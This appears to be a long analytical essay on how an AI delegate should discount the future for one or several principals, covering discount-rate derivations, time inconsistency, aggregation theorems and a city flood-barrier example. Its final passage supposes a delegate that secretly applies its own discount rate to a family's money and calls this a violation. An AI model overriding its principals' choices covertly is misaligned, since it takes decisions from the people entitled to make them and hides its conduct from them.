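Tannira and Bettencourt derive a rule for how long to wait for a reward, given a discount rate that has to be chosen separately. The reward's discounted value rises as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate, so the best time to collect is when the two rates become equal. Suppose a forest gains the same number of dollars in value every year from planting. At age t its value grows at a rate of 1/t, so the owner should fell it after 20 years at a discount rate of 5% and after 100 years at 1%.

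In their retirement example, Tannira and Bettencourt use the yearly chance of dying as the whole discount rate. With typical wage curves, this gives retirement ages between 62 and 67, close to those in the United States. They had to assume that a 65-year-old's yearly chance of dying was about 0.7%, compared with 1% to 1.6% in life tables. More importantly, using mortality alone assumes a δ of zero, meaning that a person certain to survive wouldn't discount at all.

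Evolutionary biology comes closest to deriving a discount rate from facts. An organism that delays reproduction may die first, and in a growing population each later offspring is a smaller share of the total. The discount rate on reproduction is therefore the mortality rate plus the population growth rate. In Tannira and Bettencourt's example of a human-like species, population growth contributes about 1.8% a year.

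This derivation works only because it assumes that the goal is to leave descendants as fast as possible. By that measure, preventing the death of someone who can no longer reproduce has no value. An AI delegate that adopted the resulting discount rate because it came from first principles would have no reason to pay for a grandmother's heart operation. A family that wants the operation has a different goal, and demographic data cannot show that the family is mistaken.

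### Learning patience from behaviour

Perhaps the delegate could learn its principal's goal by watching what the principal does. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by inferring which reward would explain a person's behaviour. It needs a model of how preferences lead to choices, and a common one assumes that people usually pick the better option but make mistakes more often when the options are close in value.

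Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume that people discount at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, allow for any other pattern, including the hyperbolic curve that fits human choices better. They assume that the observer already knows the person's discount function and has unlimited data. Even then, many rewards fit the behaviour equally well. In almost any task that is certain to end, some of these rewards lead to different behaviour if the observer plans with a discount function that gives the next step a different weight.

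Suppose a man gives next year's well-being half the weight of this year's, and his choices reveal that taking a certain course is worth 1 unit more to him than not taking it. The course may be hard work that lowers his well-being by 4 units this year and raises it by 10 next year, since −4 + 5 = 1. Or it may be fun that raises his well-being by 6 units this year and lowers it by 10 next year because he neglects his job, since 6 − 5 = 1. He behaves the same way in both cases. A delegate that gave next year a weight of 0.9 would calculate a gain of 5 in the first case and a loss of 3 in the second, so his choices alone don't determine whether it should enrol him.

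The ambiguity does little harm if the delegate only copies his choices in familiar situations, but it becomes a problem when the delegate tries to serve his interests more patiently than he does. The result concerns only behaviour, so the delegate could still ask him whether he enjoys the course.

In practice the delegate wouldn't know his discount function either. Suppose a woman gives half weight to a benefit ten years away, as the curve 1/(1 + 0.1t) implies. She may have different reasons for this, and her choices between dates can look the same whichever applies. If she cares less about her later years, the delegate should take that preference seriously. If she can't foresee how good the benefit will be, the delegate should give her a better forecast. If she doubts that she will ever receive it, the delegate should investigate the hazard that might prevent it. Tannira and Bettencourt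 show that uncertainty about a hazard that averages 10% a year can produce exactly this curve.

### Impatience that the principal regrets

Even a correct account of someone's impatience leaves open whether to copy it. Skalse and Abate give the example of a person who can buy a gym membership at a cost of 1, exercise one step later at a cost of 16, and enjoy a benefit of 30 one step after that. The person discounts by 1/(1 + t). Before buying, the whole plan is worth

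−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so it looks worthwhile. After buying, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

so the person would rather go home.

Skalse and Abate describe three ways to behave in this position. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises as planned. A naive person buys it and then goes home, having paid 1 for nothing. A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and never buys. All three have the same discount function, so a delegate can't work out from it which of them to imitate. Copying the naive person would be worst, because it wastes money by the person's own preferences at every point. To choose between the other two, the delegate must decide whether the earlier plan should override the later wish.

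Regret is useful evidence here, but it has more than one explanation. In Gabaix and Laibson's theory, people change their minds because they see an event more clearly as it approaches. Someone who gets to the gym and decides not to exercise may have just noticed a sore knee, and a delegate that enforced the plan would be following the less informed judgement. People who change their minds for this reason don't want to restrict their future choices, whereas people who know they lack self-control may want a delegate to hold them to a plan. Wanting to be held to a plan is therefore good evidence of a self-control problem, but not wanting it proves little, because people who don't know they lack self-control don't expect to need help.

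Suppose the family has planned every spring for six years to install the drains the following spring, and has put it off each time. A delegate that learned only from what the family did would conclude that the family didn't want the drains. If the family says afterwards that it was wrong to wait, knew the relevant facts each time, and still wants the drains next year, the delegate has good reason not to copy the delay. But if the family prefers holidays and doesn't regret them, a delegate that overruled it would be imposing its own patience. Facts about what the family knew and regretted can make one answer much more reasonable, though giving weight to regret is itself a value judgement.

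| Source of apparent patience or impatience | What evidence can settle | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | How rich the people affected are likely to be | How much less an extra unit should count when it goes to richer people |
| Hazards | How likely each plan is to leave someone who benefits | How much a later person's well-being counts if that person exists, and how much risk is acceptable |
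| Foresight | How accurate forecasts are at each distance | How much a distant effect matters once it is known |
| Waiting rules | When to act, given a goal and a discount rate | Which goal to pursue |
| Behaviour | What the principal chose, knew and later regretted | Whether to follow the plan, the later impulse or the regret |

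## Acting for people who differ in patience

Many AI delegates will have several principals, and people who agree on every fact can still differ in δ. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) describes a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which 86.5% of the variation in patience was within countries. Even two people with the same δ can have reasons to save differently. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) cites an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50% longer than he can.

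Suppose a sister and brother own the apartment building together. Their spending will stay level, so each one's discount rate is δ, 1% for her and 7% for him. The drains would prevent flood damage worth $33,600 today at her rate and $3,300 at his, so she wants to spend the $10,000 on them and he doesn't. Could the delegate just take an average?

### Averaging discount factors

The two obvious ways to average give different answers. Averaging the two rates gives 4%, which makes the avoided damage worth $10,400, while averaging the two present values gives $18,500.

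Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued for averaging the discount factors, which is the same as averaging the present values. With equal weight on 1% and 7%, the average factor after t years is

A(t) = ½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.07t)

and the single rate that would give the same result is −ln A(t) / t.

| Years from now | Factor at 1% | Factor at 7% | Average factor | Equivalent yearly rate |
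|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.932 | 0.961 | 3.96% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% |
| 50 | 0.607 | 0.030 | 0.318 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.0009 | 0.184 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 0.135 | 0.0000008 | 0.068 | 1.35% |

The rate starts near 4% and falls towards 1%. After a century, 99.8% of the average comes from the patient view, because compound interest has reduced the other factor almost to nothing. Weitzman's proof is a general version of this. The rate that applies at any date is a weighted average of the possible rates, with each one weighted by what remains of its discount factor, and the lowest rate's share of the weight tends to 100%. (Averaging over uncertain growth is one reason that official rates such as Britain's decline with time.)

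*Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (Brody and Hughston, 2018) applies the same formula to a population. If people's rates, including a few close to zero, follow an exponential distribution with mean L, the average discount factor is 1/(1 + Lt). This is the hyperbolic curve again, although each person discounts at a constant rate. A model trained on the pooled choices of many users could therefore learn a discounting pattern that none of them has.

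Weitzman was writing about uncertainty, and his rates were possible future returns on capital. A government that plans on a falling rate and later learns that capital returns 7% has a good reason to change its plan. The siblings won't learn anything similar, because in forty years she will still discount at 1% and he at 7%. Abandoning a plan because their rates differ would therefore be time-inconsistent.

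Averaging present values is also questionable in Weitzman's own case. Gollier (2009), in *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?*, calls it arbitrary to accept any project whose average present value is positive. A dollar invested for a century grows to about $2.70 at 1% and $1,100 at 7%. Those amounts average about $550, equivalent to a return of 6.3% a year, so averaging final amounts makes the highest rate dominate.

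### Plans that the group abandons

In Jackson and Yariv's example of the inconsistency, Constantine and Patience share everything they consume. For each day of delay, Constantine multiplies well-being by 0.5 and Patience by 0.8. They choose the option with the larger combined total.

Two people value well-being a day away at 0.5 and 0.8 of its value today, and they choose the option with the higher combined value. Offered 10 units each today or 15 each tomorrow, they take the 10, because 10 + 10 = 20 is more than 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both options are a day further away, they plan to wait for the 15, because 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35 is more than 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13. But when the day comes, the totals are 20 and 19.5 again, so they take the 10, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

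When a group adds up the discounted well-being of people who share the same utility function but differ in patience, the patient members' preferences count for more in the total as the choice becomes more distant. This holds as long as at least two different discount factors have some weight.

A permanently fixed compromise discount factor would keep the group consistent but has a different fault. Suppose one person cares only about the first of three periods (a discount factor of 0) and another cares equally about all three (a factor of 1). The compromise is 0.5.

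| Plan | Well-being in periods 1, 2 and 3 | Value at factor 0 | Value at factor 0.5 | Value at factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Both people prefer B to A, but a delegate that used a compromise between their discount rates would choose A. The impatient person prefers B because it is better in the first period, and the patient person prefers it because its total is higher. At a rate in between, B's loss in the middle outweighs its gains.

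Voting doesn't help either. If a third person really has a factor of 0.5, a majority prefers B to A, a different majority prefers C to B, and yet another majority prefers A to C. The person with the median discount factor doesn't decide the outcome, and a delegate that put the plans to a vote could make any of the three plans win by changing the order of the votes.

### What the impossibility results rule out

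Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, found that a group can respect unanimous preferences, ignore the past and be time-consistent only if each person's well-being adds up over time and the group ranks futures by a weighted sum of individual utilities. If the group's ranking of two futures must also stay the same when both are delayed equally, everyone must have the same constant discount rate.

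Zuber allowed each person to have separate consumption, while Jackson and Yariv proved a similar result for people who share a single stream of consumption, such as a household or the users of a public park. They assume that each member discounts at a constant rate and that a smooth function scores the group's options. The group must prefer one stream to another if every member does. Its ranking must not depend on when the streams start, or on periods in which they are identical. A group that meets these conditions must use the discount factor of one of its members. If all the members have different discount factors, that member's preferences alone determine the group's ranking.

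The phrase "time inconsistency" in Jackson and Yariv's results covers more than it seems to. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, separate three properties:

- A group is time-consistent if the plan it thinks best today is still the one it thinks best tomorrow.
- It is time-invariant if it ranks the possible futures in the same way whenever it makes the decision.
- Its preferences are stationary if delaying two options equally doesn't change which one it prefers today.

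Any two of stationarity, consistency and invariance imply the third. A group whose choices reflect the preferences of people with different discount factors can't have stationary preferences, so it has to give up either consistency or invariance. Jackson and Yariv assumed invariance, so the group in their model is inconsistent.

To stay consistent instead, the group multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor after every step. If Constantine and Patience start with equal weights, after one day their weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.8. The group compares 13 with 13.35, as it did the day before, and waits as planned. The drawback is that Constantine soon has almost no influence. After ten days, Patience has 99% of the weight.

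Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives them equal shares and returns ten years later to find that Ada has spent much more of hers than Bertha. A time-invariant planner would count the sisters equally again and give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find that unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her money. A time-consistent planner would let each sister keep what she has left.

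The argument is weaker when the people deciding change. In another of Millner and Heal's examples, a nation finds enough oil to last for generations, and the citizens alive at any time vote on how much to extract. People born later have not enjoyed any earlier share, and they never agreed to the original weights. Millner and Heal expect each generation to set the weights afresh, though they offer this as a description, not an ethical ideal.

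Even within one generation, consistency can have harsh results. Pakhnin describes a proof by the economist Truman Bewley that under any efficient plan for sharing an economy's output, everyone except the most patient person eventually consumes almost nothing. If the siblings shared a steady income this way, with η = 1 and equal shares at the start, the sister's share would keep growing and reach 92% after forty years. The brother would never receive more than half in any year unless the two could also borrow or save. With borrowing, he could spend heavily at first. But a delegate would need a good reason to treat his earlier agreement as binding once he was old and had nothing left.

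Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment in which people acted as planners, choosing payments for others. The experimenters set the recipients' discount factors by giving tokens of different colours different exchange rates. About three quarters of the planners showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Millner and Heal point out that each planner made only one-off choices and never returned to a plan once part of it had happened. The experiment therefore shows that the planners' preferences weren't stationary, but not that they would have departed from a plan.

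### Planners who doubt their own theories

The disagreement is easier to handle if the people involved admit that they might change their minds. The planners in Millner's *Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (2020) admit this, and so they agree about the distant future. Each values the future partly by the judgements of their later selves, including selves who hold theories the planner now rejects.

Suppose one planner has a δ of 1% and another has a δ of 7%, and each sees a 1-in-40 chance every year of switching to the other's theory. If they ignored that chance, they would give well-being a century from now weights of 0.37 and 0.0009, which differ by a factor of 400. Taking it into account changes the weights to about 0.089 and 0.032, which differ by a factor of less than three. In the long run, both planners discount each further year at the same rate, 2.6%.

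The two planners agree only on that yearly rate. The impatient planner still gives any distant benefit about 36% as much weight as the patient one. Jaakkola and Millner, in *Nondogmatic Climate Policy*, found a similar narrowing in climate economics. If planners admit that their views could change once every forty years, the range of carbon costs they recommend shrinks by a factor of 4.6.

The shared rate can exceed the most patient planner's rate, but Millner proves that it approaches that rate as the planners' doubt shrinks towards zero. In the two-planner version, the shared rate is 1.5% if the yearly chance of switching views is 1 in 200 and 1.1% if it is 1 in 1,000. The long-run δ of zero that Freeman and Groom connect with this work therefore requires planners who seriously consider a δ of zero but hardly ever change their minds.

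The result depends on some demanding assumptions. Each planner must give some weight to every rival theory, at least through a chain of possible conversions, and treat a change of mind as a judgement worth respecting. Ramsey, who blamed discounting on a weak imagination, might have seen his own conversion to a δ of 7% as a fault to guard against. Millner's *Non-paternalistic social discounting* derives agreement on long-run values from a different motive, experts' wish not to impose their opinions on others. A delegate can't supply either attitude for its principals. If the brother is sure that he will never share his sister's view, Millner's theorem doesn't apply to them.

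### One reward for several goals

Engineers face the same problem when they combine several goals in one AI agent. The standard method in reinforcement learning gives the agent a Markovian reward, meaning one that depends only on the present situation and the action taken, whatever happened before. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves that no such reward can combine goals with different discount factors if the combination has to satisfy four axioms:

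- The preferences behind each goal, and the combined preferences, follow the standard rules for choice under risk. They form a coherent ranking. Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't reverse their order, and a small enough chance of a much worse or much better option doesn't change a preference.
- The agent is time-consistent, so it keeps to its plans.
- If every goal is indifferent between two plans, the combined preferences are indifferent too.
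- The method works for any goals that satisfy the first two axioms, whatever their discount factors, and every goal can affect the result.

The proof uses Harsanyi's theorem, which makes the combined value a sum with fixed weights, V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. Seen from today, tomorrow's values have the weights w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂. Tomorrow the agent will use w₁ and w₂. The two sets of weights lead to the same choices only if they are proportional, so there must be a single γ for which

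w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ

That is possible only if γ₁ = γ₂.

Pitis illustrates the problem with an agent that can work or play at each step. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Working forever has a total value of 3.00, playing once and then working forever has 3.20, and playing twice first has 3.18. So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the calculation is the same, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is worth 1.00, the least of these plans.

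His remedy is to make the reward depend on the past by multiplying each goal's weight by its own discount factor after every step. After one step, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Starting work now is then worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work. The agent only has to remember one extra number for each goal. The same updating of weights keeps Constantine and Patience to their plan.

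The remedy doesn't determine how the agent should discount its combined reward, which Pitis calls a normative question and leaves open. He also suggests that an objective rate of time preference, if one existed, would remove the difficulty by giving every goal the same discount factor. But facts about growth, hazards and foresight don't supply such a rate.

A more practical worry is that the preferences at the first step control everything that follows. Pitis therefore proposes "historical discounting", in which the agent mixes the inherited weights with new ones at each step. In one of his examples, the agent's preferences shift over ten steps towards valuing an occasional break. With inherited weights alone, it plays once and then works forever, a plan worth 3.200 when judged by its first-step preferences. If it keeps 90% of the inherited weights at each step, it plays once, works for 14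 steps and then takes a break every ten steps. Judged by the same first-step preferences, this plan is worth 3.105, about 3% less.

### A hotel with two owners

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) works out what an AI agent should do for Alice and Bob, who own a hotel. Alice's yearly discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The hotel now earns each of them $3 million a year. If they expand it, each pays $1 million and earns nothing that year, then earns $6 million every year afterwards.

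If they wait k years before expanding, a person with discount factor λ gets a total value, in millions of dollars, of

(3 − 4λ^k + 7λ^(k+1)) / (1 − λ)

| Years of waiting | Alice | Bob | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand the hotel at once and Bob never would, but the best joint plan is to wait two years. On the day it happens, the expansion is worth 2 to Alice and −2.5 to Bob. Delay shrinks his loss faster than her gain. Valued from the start, expanding after two years is worth 0.89 to Alice and −0.28 to Bob.

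An agent that makes a new plan every year never expands the hotel. In the first year, the best plan is to wait two years, so it waits. A year later, the hotel and the owners' discount factors are the same, so the best plan is again to wait two years. The owners end up with 13.5, less than if the agent had expanded the hotel after one, two or three years.

Even an agent that knew it would recalculate every year, and so never expand, would put off the expansion each time. It would value expanding now at 13.0 and every kind of delay at 13.5 or more.

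The agent needs to remember how many years have passed. If it multiplies the owners' weights by their discount factors each year, Alice's weight after two years is four times Bob's, and expanding immediately is then the best choice. Without memory, the agent could do somewhat better by choosing at random. Expanding with a one-in-four chance each year gives an expected joint value of 13.67.

Bahmani and colleagues prove that an agent can always reach the best joint value by tracking only the current situation and the number of steps taken. Such a plan is fairly quick to calculate unless two discount factors are extremely close. Finding the best rule that uses no memory is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. For the distant future, their algorithm first keeps only the actions that are best for the most patient principal. The preferences of less patient principals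 affect only the choice among the remaining actions.

Part of the conflict comes from making Alice and Bob share every gain and loss equally. If Alice has other savings, they could expand at once, and she could pay Bob the $4 million he loses in the first year in exchange for his extra $3 million every year after that. Bob would be exactly as well off as if the hotel had never expanded, Alice's total would rise from 9 to 13, and the joint value would be 17.5. A delegate should therefore look for such a trade before trying to combine its principals' discount factors. But nobody can divide a stable climate this way, or pay the people of 2126 to accept a worse one.

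### Whose patience counts

If no trade is possible, every way of combining Alice and Bob has a cost.

| Rule | When the hotel expands | Joint value | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Alice | At once | 13.00 | Ignores Bob |
| Follow Bob | Never | 13.50 | Ignores Alice |
| Use one average discount factor, 1/2 | Never | 13.50 | Can reject a plan that both prefer |
| Weight them equally afresh each year | Never | 13.50 | The agent keeps abandoning its plan |
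| Weight them equally at first, then update | After two years | 14.11 | Bob's influence fades |
| Judge each plan by its least favourable valuation | Never | 13.50 | One person can block the others |

The last rule is a simple case of a method for cautious decision-makers in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (Dong-Xuan and Bich, 2024). The delegate converts each plan into an equivalent steady income at every discount factor it takes seriously, then picks the plan whose lowest figure is highest. Here it picks never expanding, because that is worth a steady $3 million a year to both owners and every other plan is worth less to Bob. The full method also lets the decision-maker take some discount factors less seriously than others.

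The joint values in the table are the sums of the owners' totals, with equal weights in the first year. Updating the weights maximises that same sum, so the values aren't neutral evidence for that rule. Someone who thought Bob should count twice as much would want the hotel to expand after three years instead of two.

There is a respectable argument for giving Bob more weight. Adding up discounted well-being gives patient people more influence, because they care about more of the future. A benefit of 1 a year forever is worth 101 to the sister and about 15 to the brother. A delegate could instead scale each person's weights so that everyone's add up to the same total, which Jackson and Yariv note economists sometimes do.

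Even "equal weights" is incomplete without a date. The siblings' drains show how much depends on it.

| How the delegate weights the siblings | Value today of the avoided damage |
|---|---|
| Equally in 2006, when they inherited the building, then updated | $26,300 |
| Equally in 2026 | $18,500 |
| Equally in total, over all years from 2026 | $7,300 |
| Equally in 2066, when the flood would come | $6,100 |

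The drains cost $10,000, so the delegate installs them under the first two methods but not the other two. An earlier date favours the sister because the brother's weight has had longer to shrink. All four methods treat the siblings equally in some sense, and the decision can change without either sibling changing their view of the future.

The starting date can also change by accident. Suppose the hotel's owners replace their AI agent with a newer model every year, and each new model begins by weighting the owners equally. Each would sensibly plan to expand in two years, so the hotel would never expand.

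## Ways to set the patience of an AI delegate

Suppose a city's AI delegate can spend £10 million now on a flood barrier that would prevent a £100 million loss in a hundred years. Both sums are adjusted for inflation, and the loss is certain without the barrier. The discount rates from the climate dispute give very different present values for the loss.

| Source of the rate | Discount rate | Present value of the loss | Build the barrier? |
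|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 1.4% | £24.9m | Yes |
| Median in the expert surveys | 2% | £13.8m | Yes |
| Schedule recommended to the British Treasury in 2026 | 3%, falling to 2.25% | £7.8m | No |
| Earlier British schedule | 3.5%, falling to 2.5% | £5.1m | No |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | 5.5% | £0.5m | No |

If the discount rate follows a schedule, the delegate multiplies the growth factors for each period. The 2026 schedule has 30 years at 3%, 45 at 2.5% and 25 at 2.25%. The growth factors for these periods multiply to 12.9, so £100 million in 100 years has a present value of £7.8 million. At a constant rate, the barrier breaks even at 2.33%.

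The third row depends heavily on how the barrier's risk is classified, as well as on patience. Without the extra percentage point that Freeman and Groom add for ordinary project risk, their schedule would value the loss at £20.7 million. If the barrier counted as social insurance, the value would be £33.9 million. Both figures use the same δ as the row, 0.5%. A local flood barrier probably wouldn't qualify as social insurance, because Freeman and Groom reserve that category for severe risks to the whole of society. But a delegate that could choose the category itself could get either answer.

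The kind of loss matters too. If the flood would destroy a wetland, Freeman and Groom would by default raise the value of its services in line with incomes. At growth of 1.5% a year, a wetland worth £100 million at today's prices would be worth £443 million in 2126, discounted to £34 million today on their standard schedule. They adjust the value and leave the discount rate unchanged. In their survey, 55% of the 73 people who answered the question opposed adjusting the rate for environmental projects, and none of the 11 invited experts clearly supported it.

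### Copying the principal or the market

The simplest rule is to copy the principal's own discount rate. This leaves people with authority over their own lives and doesn't require the developer to take a position on δ. For a delegate managing a woman's retirement savings, it is probably the right place to start, as long as the delegate asks her about regret and doesn't infer her rate from her spending alone.

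Inferring a discount rate from past choices works badly for the city. Suppose that last year the council refused to spend £1 million to avoid a £2 million repair bill in twenty years. The delegate could infer a discount rate of at least 3.5% and reject the flood barrier. But the council may have refused because it had no money or faced an election, and neither reason shows what it thinks it owes the people of 2126. Even a perfect measure of what today's residents want would have limited authority, since hardly any of them will be alive when the flood comes.

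The delegate could instead discount at the return the city could earn on the money elsewhere. A fund that earned more than 2.33% a year for a century would turn £10 million into more than £100 million, so the city would do better to invest in the fund than to build the barrier. At 2.2%, about what long-dated inflation-linked British government bonds yielded in June 2026, the fund would reach only £88 million and the barrier would be better. At 5.5%, the fund would reach £2.1 billion.

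Freeman and Groom call it "a simple error" to compare a safe, long-term public project with a risky, short-term private one. The barrier's benefit is certain in this example, so government bonds are the right comparison. But after a forty-year bond matured, the city would have to reinvest the money for another sixty years at unknown rates, and every council until 2126 would have to leave it invested.

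Any delegate should check the alternatives, because doing so keeps it from making poor investments in the name of future generations. But, as with the family's drains, the return on an alternative investment matters only if the city would actually invest the money. If the city would otherwise spend the £10 million on a festival, the delegate still has to decide how much a loss in 2126 matters compared with a festival in 2026.

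### A near-zero δ or an expert median

Most moral philosophers favour a near-zero δ. It suits the barrier because the people who would suffer the flood can't object to the council's impatience. However, it is an incomplete instruction. With δ at 0.1% and growth of 1.5%, the loss is worth £20.4 million if η is 1, £14.1 million if η is 1.25 and £4.7 million if η is 2. A developer that told its delegates only to treat all generations equally would leave them free to accept or reject the barrier.

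A near-zero δ gives errors in distant forecasts almost full weight, so a delegate that used it would need a separate way to discount its own overconfidence. It would also be presumptuous to apply a near-zero δ to the private spending of someone who knows the facts and wants to enjoy the money sooner.

An expert median doesn't depend on one developer's opinions, and a developer could publish its source. The median overall rate was 2% among both economists and philosophers. But the economists were recommending a risk-free rate for long-lived public projects. If the delegate adds a percentage point for ordinary project risk, the present value of the loss falls from £13.8 million to £5.2 million, and the barrier is no longer worth building. Nobody asked the experts, also, how to discount the savings of a particular sixty-year-old, a choice that depends more on that person's health and income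 than on national economic growth.

The median is a reasonable fallback for a public decision when the principal has given no instructions, but it is a poor substitute for asking the principal if they are available.

### Showing several rates and asking

The delegate could show the council the table of present values and let it choose. Or it could give the council only the break-even rate, which is easier to understand. The barrier is worth building if the council discounts money at less than 2.33% a year.

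Freeman and Groom oppose the use of several discount rates in government. They argue that a present value is an expected value, so it is a single number that should already include uncertainty about growth and risk. An analyst who then tries a higher rate for safety counts the same risk twice. Analysts also have no rule for what to do when the results conflict. The old British guidance told officials to describe the difference between the results at δ = 0.5% and δ = 0 as a transfer of wealth, but not how to use that difference in a decision. Freeman and Groom looked for evidence that using several rates is useful and found none. They also cite a 1974 warning by the economists Ian Little and James Mirrlees that the practice can become "an excuse not to try to quantify things".

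The IFoA's actuaries wanted officials to consider repeating every appraisal without the growth term, ηg, to show what would happen if people turned out much poorer than expected. Under the old British formula, dropping the term would have lowered the rate to 1.5% and valued the city's loss at £22.6 million. Freeman and Groom reject the idea. They have a point, because a good discount rate already allows for the chance of slow growth, and the actuaries' test doesn't account for how likely slow growth is.

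They are less convincing about δ. They concede that disagreement over the parameters can't be averaged away the way uncertainty about the economy can. They still argue that the Treasury is better placed to settle the matter than the analyst of each project, who may not know what to do with two answers. By the same reasoning, a family is better placed than its AI delegate when the family's own money is at stake, and the city council is better placed than the delegate when the decision is about a barrier.

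The delegate should ask its principal in advance about a few plain cases, record the answers and apply them consistently. This is better than asking before every decision, which would be tiresome and would let the principal pick whichever rate favoured a pet project. The delegate should still check with the principal when a decision is large or close to breaking even.

### Checking burdens separately

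Kelleher proposes keeping δ at zero and checking separately whether the result is unfair to people alive now. Setting δ to zero in the 2026 schedule raises the value of the city's loss from £7.8 million to £12.7 million, so the barrier passes the first stage.

The second stage is to work out who pays. If the city has 500,000 residents, the barrier costs each of them £20. With the same population in 2126, the flood would cost each resident £200, but if growth were 1.5% a year, they would be 4.4 times as rich, so the loss would feel like about £45 today. Charging someone £20 now to prevent that loss is not an unreasonable burden.

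If the council charged the whole cost to 5,000 households beside the river, at £2,000 each, the present value would be the same as before, but the plan might well be unfair. The remedy would be to spread the cost more widely. Raising δ would instead cancel the barrier and leave the unfair charging policy in place for the next project.

Checking each project separately isn't enough when a delegate can find projects quickly. If it found a hundred as good as the barrier, each would cost £20 per resident and pass the check, but together they would cost each resident £2,000. The council therefore needs to keep a running total of what residents pay for benefits that arrive after their lifetimes, and perhaps set a yearly limit on it.

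The undiscounted table that Freeman and Groom prefer would list a cost of £10 million in 2026 and a benefit of £100 million in 2126. It wouldn't show how large each sum is for the people who pay or receive it, so the figures per person are useful to add.

Their worry that no institution will reliably carry out the check is easier to address with an AI delegate than with a ministry, because a developer can prevent the delegate from making a large payment until a named person has approved the distribution of costs. The weakness is that no formula determines whether that distribution is fair. A council that turned down every long-term project at the second stage would be as impatient in practice as one with a high δ, though it would have to give its reasons.

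### Choosing the target first

Another approach is to set a target for the future and then find the cheapest way to meet it. De Ávila Peres (2024), in *Social Discounting and the Tragedy of the Horizon*, a working paper from Brazil's central bank, recommends this as a way around the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus. A government starts from a commitment it has already made, such as the Paris Agreement, and calculates the carbon price that would meet it, without having to put a value on damage centuries away.

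The argument is partly about legitimacy. De Ávila Peres objects that the descriptive approach takes δ from market behaviour, which is shaped by self-interest and bias, even though the question calls for political deliberation. The prescriptive approach requires citizens to accept a demanding moral view about people who don't yet belong to their political community. Neither camp offers reasons the other could be expected to accept. A target set by a political process has a better claim to bind both camps, and people who favour different values of δ may be able to agree on it.

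De Ávila Peres adds that this separates how to value the future from what people today should do. Someone can then believe that future people matter equally without accepting that the present generation must make every sacrifice that would benefit future people.

Britain already sets a carbon price for appraisals in this way. Freeman and Groom suggest a similar approach for losses that more consumption can't make up for, and cite a proposal to base biodiversity prices on legal targets.

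The city council could decide that people in 2126 must be safe from the flood. Suppose the delegate finds two ways to achieve this, a £10 million barrier now or a £30 million one in forty years. The later barrier has a present value of £17.2 million at 1.4% and £3.5 million at 5.5%, so the delegate should build now at the lower rate and wait at the higher one. The discount rate still matters, but it now changes the present value by a factor of about five, compared with more than fifty when the delegate was deciding whether to prevent the flood at all. The rate now determines only whether people in 2026 or 2066 pay, because the people of 2126 are safe either way.

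Somebody still has to choose the target, and their patience affects how strict it is. A target can also become unreasonable when circumstances change. If the cost of the barrier rose to £200 million, a delegate that followed the target literally would spend twice the value of what the flood would destroy. The council should therefore set a maximum cost above which the delegate has to ask it again. With that addition, a target is probably the best rule for a large danger that a whole community shares. It is less useful for the thousands of ordinary decisions that nobody has set a target for.

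### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimisation includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Both values would apply to tenants in a flooded ground-floor flat, but neither determines how much weight to give a flood forty years from now.

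The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec deals more directly with immediate and considered wishes. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The passage also warns against the opposite fault, in which a model decides for itself what a person truly wants or which path a later society ought to take. The model should point out consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

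Under this guidance, the delegate of a family that keeps putting off work on its drains should bring up the flood, mention that the family has regretted earlier delays, and let the family decide. A delegate that secretly applied Stern's δ to the family's own money would violate the guidance, even if it meant well. The passage gives no discount rate, and it is less helpful when the family's impatience would mainly hurt other people.

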